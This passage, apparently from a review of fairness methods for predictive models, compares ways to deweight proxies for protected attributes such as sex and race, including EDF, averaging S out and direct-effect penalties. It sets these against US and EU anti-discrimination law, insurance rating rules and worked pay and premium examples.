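In *Counterfactual fairness*, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou pursue the narrower aim of removing only the direct effect of S, meaning the difference S would make if every other variable stayed the same. They add a penalty to the loss to discourage the model from learning this effect through other variables. To compare similar people without matching them on every variable, they use the estimated probability of group membership given X. The method needs S in training but not at prediction, and it works for any model trained step by step using derivatives, including boosted trees. In tests on synthetic data, Adult and a private credit dataset, it reduced unfairness with a small loss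 in performance.

Di Stefano and colleagues use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where women had a lower admission rate overall, but the bias disappeared when researchers accounted for the departments applicants had chosen. A method that removes direct effects would leave the influence of department alone, while an analyst using EDF might treat department as a proxy and limit it. Which is better depends on whether it is fair for department to affect the result. Di Stefano and colleagues require the analyst to decide this beforehand for every variable in X.

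Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, penalize unfairness when choosing which variables to include. Their procedure adds variables one at a time, scoring each candidate on the gain in accuracy and the change in unfairness, with a user-set weight on unfairness. In most combinations of the four datasets, three classifiers and six unfairness measures they tested, unfairness fell as the weight rose. As in EDF, the user can adjust a setting, but the procedure still either includes a variable or leaves it out.

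*A Geometric Solution to Fair Representations* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2020) adjusts the data before training. The method splits each variable into a part that S explains and a remainder, as Komiyama does, then adds back a chosen fraction of the explained part. The analyst can train any model on the adjusted variables. On several benchmark datasets, the resulting predictions were fairer and more accurate than those of several competing methods.

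Combining this adjustment with a forest is risky because a feature can still reveal S after its linear correlation with S is removed. In the pay data, 17.1% of men and 5.8% of women work in occupation 141. After full adjustment, the zero-one column for that job is 0.829 for men in the job and 0.942 for women in it. For people in other jobs, it is −0.171 for men and −0.058 for women. The column is uncorrelated with sex, but a tree can determine each person's sex from it exactly. A linear model using only this column can't, which is why the same adjustment works better in linear regression.

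### Should the prediction use S after all?

Some economists argue that changing the prediction is the wrong way to pursue fairness. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) recommend including S to make the prediction as accurate as possible, and pursuing equity in how the decision-maker uses that prediction.

To follow their argument, suppose a college has decided to admit 100 applicants from one group and 50 from another. It will get the best students by taking those with the highest predicted grades in each group, and the most accurate ranking within a group uses all the available information. The same is true for any other division of places. A college that cares more about equity should therefore change the number of places for each group, or equivalently use a different cut-off for each, rather than change the prediction. In their example, based on data about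 American students, including race in the prediction improved both the grades of those admitted and the representation of Black students.

The argument is a serious objection to deweighting in selection problems, because deweighting also changes the ranking within each group. In the earlier example, where Y is c + x + noise, the full model gives a score of 1.2 to a woman with c = 1.2 and x = 0, and 1.0 to a woman with c = 0 and x = 1. Halving the influence of c changes their scores to 0.6 and 1.25, so the second woman now ranks first. This swap does not improve the balance between women and men, and it favours the woman with the lower expected outcome.

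The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The decision-maker must want higher outcomes in every group and be free to use S both in the prediction and in the cut-offs. The recorded outcome must measure what the decision-maker values. Past pay, for example, may not do so if it reflects discrimination. The prediction must also be used to make a selection. A firm that uses predicted income to set salaries has no cut-off to move, so it would have to adjust the salaries themselves.

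Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose fitting the model with S included, then predicting as if everybody had the average value of S. Including S in the regression stops the proxies from picking up its effect. Using the same value of S for everybody at prediction ensures that two people with the same X get the same prediction.

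With the same figures as before (a $12,000 pay gap, $3,000 of it due to other variables, and X explaining 5% of the variation in sex), the options compare as follows:

| Treatment of sex | Predicted gap between a man and a woman with the same X | Predicted gap between men and women overall |
|---|---|---|
| Included | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| Left out | $0 | $3,450 |
| Included in training, then averaged out | $0 | $3,000 |
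| Ridge method with a bound of zero | −$3,000 | $0 |

Leaving sex out lets the other variables pick up 5% of its $9,000 effect, or $450. Averaging sex out removes that $450, but not the $3,000 that comes from real differences between men and women in jobs, age, education and weeks worked. Averaging therefore brings predictions only slightly closer to demographic parity here than leaving sex out does. The gain would be larger if the other variables contained more information about sex.

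The averaging takes more care when a variable has different effects in different groups. In separate regressions for men and women, Mittal and colleagues found that working in occupation 141 instead of 100 was worth $12,018 to men and $7,673 to women. The analyst then has to average the predictions from the two regressions. If the average is weighted three to one, roughly the ratio of men to women in these data, everybody's prediction would be about $10,900 higher in occupation 141 than in occupation 100.

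The main reply to the economists is that many organisations can't use S this way. Zhao and colleagues, like Lin and Booth, designed their methods for cases where privacy or the law prevents firms from collecting S. Matloff and Zhang object that the methods of Komiyama and Scutari use S even at the prediction stage, which may be illegal in some jurisdictions. The same objection applies to separate cut-offs for each group. The reply is weaker against Pope and Sydnor, whose method needs S only for the people in the training data.

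A firm that has S for training could combine the two approaches by including S in the regression, penalising the proxies as in EDF, and then averaging S out. Matloff and Zhang say that EDF would need only a slight change to include S. Including S and averaging it out without a penalty would leave the $3,000 gap in the example, and a penalty on occupation could reduce the part of that gap that comes from occupation. The coefficient on S will absorb some of the influence that the penalty removes from the proxies, but averaging S out stops this from affecting the predictions.

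The choice of method therefore depends first on when the analyst can use S:

| Method | S in training | S at prediction | What it controls | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | No | No | Influence of chosen proxies | Linear, logistic, forests, nearest neighbours, SVMs |
| FairRF | No | No | Covariance of predictions with chosen proxies | Neural networks, logistic regression, SVMs |
| Mixture-model groups | Estimated | Estimated | Dependence on estimated groups | Linear, logistic |
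| Zafar's covariance cap | Yes | No | Covariance of predictions with S | Linear, logistic, SVMs |
| Fair Forests | Yes | Not required | Information about S in each split | Trees, forests |
| Direct-effect penalty | Yes | No | Direct effect of S | Boosted trees, logistic regression and similar |
| Penalised feature selection | Yes | Only if selected | Which variables enter | Any |
| Averaging S out | Yes | No | Effect of S picked up by proxies | Mainly regression |
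| Komiyama's bound | Yes | Yes | S's share of the variance of predictions | Linear |
| Ridge penalty on S | Yes | Yes | S's share of the variance or fit | Linear, logistic, survival models |
| Partial removal of correlation | Yes | Yes | Correlation of each variable with S | Any |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | Yes | Yes | Who is selected | Any |

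## What does the law allow, and where does it already cap a variable's weight?

American law restricts the use of S and of neutral-looking variables that put one group at a disadvantage. A firm that deweights proxies is addressing the second restriction and has to avoid violating the first.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group much more than others without a good enough justification.

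The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The company hadn't shown that either requirement measured ability to do the work, and the Supreme Court ruled against it without requiring proof that it meant to discriminate.

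*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose after New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a lawsuit over disparate impact. Firefighters who had expected promotion, most of them white, sued and won. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, and that the city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. An organisation can therefore commit disparate treatment while trying to avoid disparate impact.

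Many American agencies screen for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In the earlier example of four types of engineer, the employer selected 60% of women and 80% of men, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the screen. The employer can still defend the practice as job-related and "consistent with business necessity". *Fair and explainable machine learning under current legal frameworks* (Grabowicz, 2022) calls this defence a potential loophole, because almost any variable that improves predictions might qualify. The challenger can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer equally well.

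A deweighted model could be that alternative. In the pay data, the largest penalty cut ρ² by a third and raised the average error by about 0.4%. A challenger could ask why a firm with such an option had kept the full model. (The comparison would have to use selection rates, because a lower ρ² doesn't guarantee a better four-fifths ratio.)

### Is a model without S legally safer?

Matloff and Zhang write that EDF complies with European Union regulations because it excludes S completely, unlike the methods of Komiyama and Scutari.

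The argument is strong against those two methods. With a bound of zero, the ridge method can predict higher pay for a woman than for a man with the same X, which fails the everything-else-the-same test in *Carson*. EDF can't produce such a difference. EDF has a smaller advantage over methods that use S only in training, because they also give identical predictions to people with identical X. That advantage is mostly practical. For example, many American lenders have no S to train on, because they generally may not ask applicants about their race outside mortgages and a few other exceptions.

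Leaving out S is no defence against a claim of disparate impact. The statement about Europe is too broad, because EU equality law also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. EU law still allows some proxies in insurance. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ended the use of sex in setting premiums, but later guidance from the European Commission let car insurers keep charging more for powerful engines, which men drive more often, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

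Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, argue that dropping S can itself cause discrimination. In their example, loan officers set interest rates by salary and, illegally, by race:

interest rate = base − x₁ − z

Here x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z is race, with higher values for white applicants. A third variable, x₂, measures the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood. It has no effect of its own but has a correlation of r with race. If the analyst drops z and refits, the model becomes

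interest rate = base − x₁ − r x₂

Under the new model, people pay more for living in poorer neighbourhoods, as in redlining, the historical practice of denying loans to minority areas. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination. To remove it, they fit the model with S and then average S out, much as Pope and Sydnor do, which gives base − x₁.

Deweighting x₂ moves the model in the same direction, and with a very large penalty it reaches the same answer. However, the definition of induced discrimination covers any change in the influence of a variable associated with S, relative to a process free of discrimination. If salary were also correlated with race, shrinking its coefficient below 1 would count as induced discrimination too, because salary would have less influence than in the lawful part of the decision. By this standard, an analyst should remove only the influence a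 proxy gains by standing in for S.

Their tests show why they object to going further. In one synthetic dataset, a variable was correlated with S but had no effect on the outcome. As that correlation rose, methods that enforced parity gave the variable more influence, because this let them use another variable more fully and still meet the constraint.

A more serious objection is that adjusting a model because of race may itself treat people differently by race. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) studied deep networks trained to satisfy demographic parity without receiving race or sex as an input. The more strongly the researchers enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover race or sex from the network's internal state. They then built a network that predicted both the ordinary outcome and the protected attribute, and combined the two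 predictions to produce parity. Its decisions closely matched those of the existing methods. Lohaus and colleagues concluded that both approaches amount to disparate treatment and are probably unlawful in many American settings.

EDF's adjustment has a different form. With one proxy in a linear regression,

EDF prediction = full prediction − (1 − s)βr

where β is the proxy's coefficient in the full model and r is now the part of the proxy that the other variables can't predict. The model never estimates anyone's sex. When an analyst deweights occupation, men and women in the best-paid job both get lower predictions, and by the same amount if their other variables match. In the earlier worked example with c and x, a linear guess at S explains only a quarter of the variance of this adjustment. But with a proxy that closely matches S, or with many proxies in C, the adjustment could come much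 nearer to a correction for inferred race or sex.

The analyst's purpose also matters, since occupation is in C only because of its link to sex. *Ricci* offers some protection. The Supreme Court said that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Choosing penalties before anybody applies looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. A lender that deweights a variable because some of its influence comes from its correlation with race also has a better explanation than one that raises the penalty until approval rates match. This argument is by analogy, since no court appears to have ruled on a deweighted model.

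Grabowicz takes a more permissive view of parity than Lohaus and colleagues do. In a table he describes as illustrative, he assumes that discrimination has tainted the training data. He rates simply dropping S as arguably illegal, his own method as arguably legal, and parity methods as legal affirmative action. The last rating is now harder to defend, because the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, and federal lending rules have since moved in the same direction.

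### The American rules in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability wherever they could. KPMG (2026) links that policy to new rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed the rules in November 2025 and published the final version on April 22, 2026, effective July 21.

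The old regulation referred to an "effects test" drawn from *Griggs*. The new one rejects that test, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Bureau reasons that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that this phrase refers to the reason for a decision, not its effects. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for special credit programmes.

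The rule still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. The word "advantaging" matters for EDF because a lender that shrinks a variable's coefficient to approve more Black applicants is changing a neutral criterion, and an opponent could argue that it did so to advantage a racial group. The lender could answer that it was removing an advantage the proxy had given to someone else. The rule's text doesn't settle which description is right.

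The federal change also leaves many claims open:

- Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute.
- Borrowers can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision judges no longer have to defer to the Bureau's reading of it.
- State laws in New York, Illinois and elsewhere continue to apply. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the federal rule was published.

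On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

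New Jersey has moved the other way, adopting a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers jobs, housing and home loans. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. The association says that a lender would have to prove that no less discriminatory method could reach the same goal, and that the safest way to comply would be to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). No judge had ruled when Romero wrote.

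A national lender may therefore need to show in New Jersey that it tried models with less disparate impact, but the record of those trials could help someone who accuses it of adjusting its model by race. EDF reduces this conflict because the model never uses race, but some conflict remains if the lender chooses the penalty by looking at racial gaps.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias in Europe

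An EU firm that trains a model without S still needs S to measure how much the predictions still depend on it, but data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These systems include many used for credit scoring, hiring, and pricing life and health insurance.

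The conditions are strict. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. The provider has to limit access to the specially protected data and their reuse, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not in the specially protected categories, so a firm can usually test whether a prediction depends on them under the ordinary data protection rules.

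These terms suit EDF, which uses S for auditing but not for prediction. They also cover correction, which weakens the case for EDF over methods that use S in training. A firm planning to rely on the exception should check the current text, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to widen it and delay the rules for high-risk systems.

### Finding proxies by comparing coefficients

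Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bars insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that discriminate unfairly. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a test that the state's insurance regulator drafted in 2023 for life insurers. The insurer fits two regressions of the price or the approval decision. Both include traditional underwriting factors and the newer variables being tested, but only one includes race. If a tested variable's coefficient changes when race is added, that variable may be contributing to unfair discrimination.

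Write φ for the suspect variable's coefficient without S and φ′ for its coefficient with S. In ordinary least squares, the shift is exactly

φ − φ′ = κd

where κ is the coefficient on S in the second regression, and d is the suspect variable's coefficient in a regression that predicts S from it and the other factors. A shift therefore requires two things: S must help to explain the price after the other factors, and the suspect variable must help to predict S.

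Huang and Hooker found that the usual way of judging whether a shift is due to chance overstates the uncertainty. Analysts treat φ and φ′ as independent estimates and add their variances. But both regressions use the same prices, so the two estimates tend to err in the same direction, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

They applied their correction to quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 car insurers in Illinois, covering 923 ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. S indicated whether at least half of a ZIP code's residents were non-white, and the suspect variable was the average cost of claims in the area. The correction cut the standard error of the shift by 92% on average. All 34 insurers had a significant shift under the new formula, compared with none under the old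 one. Sixteen also passed a second threshold of a shift above 10%, and the largest shift was 22.2%.

These results don't show that 16 insurers used claims costs as a stand-in for race. The area's claims cost was the only rating variable in the public data, and Huang and Hooker treat the same variable as a legitimate risk factor in another test. The claims costs dated from 2012–2014, while the quotes were from 2017. They were also totals, which don't capture each insurer's own losses. Insurers use many pricing variables that the regressions leave out, and S can pick up the effects of any that differ between white and minority areas.

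The other test was whether premiums were higher in minority areas after controlling for claims costs and whether the area was in Chicago. They were higher at all 34 insurers, by $34 to $158 a year. The limit, based on Colorado's draft, was 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, so every insurer failed.

### What the test would show for a deweighted model

The answer depends on whether the analyst runs the regressions on recorded outcomes or on the model's prices. As before, c, x and S each have variance 1, and each pair has correlation 0.5. This time S affects the outcome directly, so Y = c + x + S + noise.

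With recorded outcomes, c's coefficient is 1.33 without S and 1 with it. This 25% shift correctly shows that c's coefficient includes some of S's influence when S is left out. Deweighting can't change the figure, because the calculation doesn't use the model's predictions, but the figure helps in choosing how much to deweight. Setting s to 0.75 lowers c's coefficient to 1, but raises x's from 1.33 to 1.5, further above its true value of 1. Putting both variables in C, each with a penalty of half the number of rows, brings both coefficients to exactly 1, but an analyst needs S to find that penalty.

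Regulators usually test prices or decisions, as in Colorado's draft. If the auditor's regression contains every variable in a linear pricing model, those variables explain the price perfectly, and adding S explains nothing more. The shift is therefore zero for the full model, the reduced model and every model between them, no matter how strongly their prices depend on S.

Now suppose that the auditor has data on c but not on x:

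| s | Model's coefficient on c | Model's coefficient on x | Covariance of price with S | Shift in the auditor's coefficient on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 11% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 33% |

Deweighting c reduces the covariance between the price and S, but the test result gets worse. As x takes over c's influence, more of the price comes from a variable that the auditor can't see, and S and c both partly stand in for it. The auditor would flag c most strongly in the model that doesn't use c. An insurer that deweights proxies should therefore give the auditor all of its rating variables, and both sides should check the price gap between groups as well as the shift.

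### California's ranking of car-insurance factors

Some laws limit a variable's weight directly. California's Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, requires car insurers to base premiums on three factors, in decreasing order of importance: the driver's safety record, miles driven each year and years of driving experience. Insurers may add other factors that the state's insurance commissioner approves, such as the type of car or the frequency of claims in the area, but those have to matter less.

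Claims data don't always support this order. When they don't, the insurer has to change the weights, either by shrinking the effects of optional factors ("tempering") or by enlarging the effects of mandatory ones ("pumping"). For a simplified example, let a factor's weight be the average number of dollars by which it moves a premium up or down:

| Factor | Weight in the claims data | After tempering | After pumping |
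|---|---|---|---|
| Safety record | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Miles driven | $150 | $150 | $190 |
| Driving experience | $100 | $100 | $185 |
| Local claim frequency | $180 | $99 | $180 |

Tempering multiplies every effect of local claim frequency by 0.55, so a $360 surcharge in a high-claims area falls to $198. This is deweighting with s = 0.55, except that the law sets the limit relative to another variable. The limit is easier to check than an EDF penalty because it applies to the variable's effect on prices, which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

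A cap's effect depends heavily on how regulators group the factors. Earlier regulations compared driving experience with the average weight of the optional factors. An insurer whose four optional factors weighed $180, $20, $10 and $10 had an average of $55 and passed without changing anything. Regulations adopted in 2006 require each optional factor to weigh less than driving experience. But the frequency and severity of local claims still count as separate factors, so at $99 each they could together move premiums by almost as much as the safety record.

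Evidence on the effect of this ranking is limited. ProPublica's 2017 study, the source of the Illinois quotes, found that higher prices in minority neighbourhoods were less widespread in California than in Illinois, Missouri and Texas. Limiting the weight of location may explain the difference, but California also regulates insurers more strictly in other ways, including prior approval of rates, so the comparison can't isolate the ranking's effect.

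The ranking also wasn't designed to make premiums independent of a protected attribute. Driving experience is a very strong proxy for age, and Proposition 103 requires it to have a large weight. In the example, pumping nearly doubles that weight, which would make premiums depend more on age.

### Limits on the use of age

Some American rules let firms use a protected attribute but limit its effect. Under federal lending rules, lenders may include age in a statistically sound credit score, but they may not count being 62 or older against an applicant. This limits the direction of the effect but not its size.

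The Affordable Care Act of 2010 limits how much age can affect health insurance premiums. Insurers selling to individuals and small employers may charge older adults at most three times as much as young adults for the same plan. The standard federal schedule sets premiums as multiples of the premium at age 21: 1.278 at 40, 1.786 at 50, 2.714 at 60 and 3 from age 64. States can be stricter, and New York doesn't allow premiums to vary by age.

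Because older adults' medical costs are more than three times as high, the cap makes younger customers subsidise older ones. Suppose that a market has equal numbers of young adults who cost $3,000 a year and older adults who cost $15,000, and that premiums exactly cover costs:

| | Young adult's premium | Older adult's premium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $3,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Cap of 3 to 1 | $4,500 | $13,500 | $9,000 |
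| Cap of 3 to 1, after a fifth of the young adults leave | $4,579 | $13,737 | $9,158 |

Each young adult pays $1,500 more than they cost, while each older adult pays $1,500 less. If some young adults leave because of the higher price, premiums rise for everyone who stays. Federal subsidies tied to income reduce this effect by limiting what many customers pay, regardless of the full premium. Similar transfers occur when a firm uses EDF predictions to set prices, since people whose proxy values signal low costs pay more than they would under the full model.

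The cap reduces the gap by a quarter, but age still completely determines the premium, so the correlation between age group and premium is 1 with or without the cap. An analyst who used only ρ² would conclude that the law had no effect.
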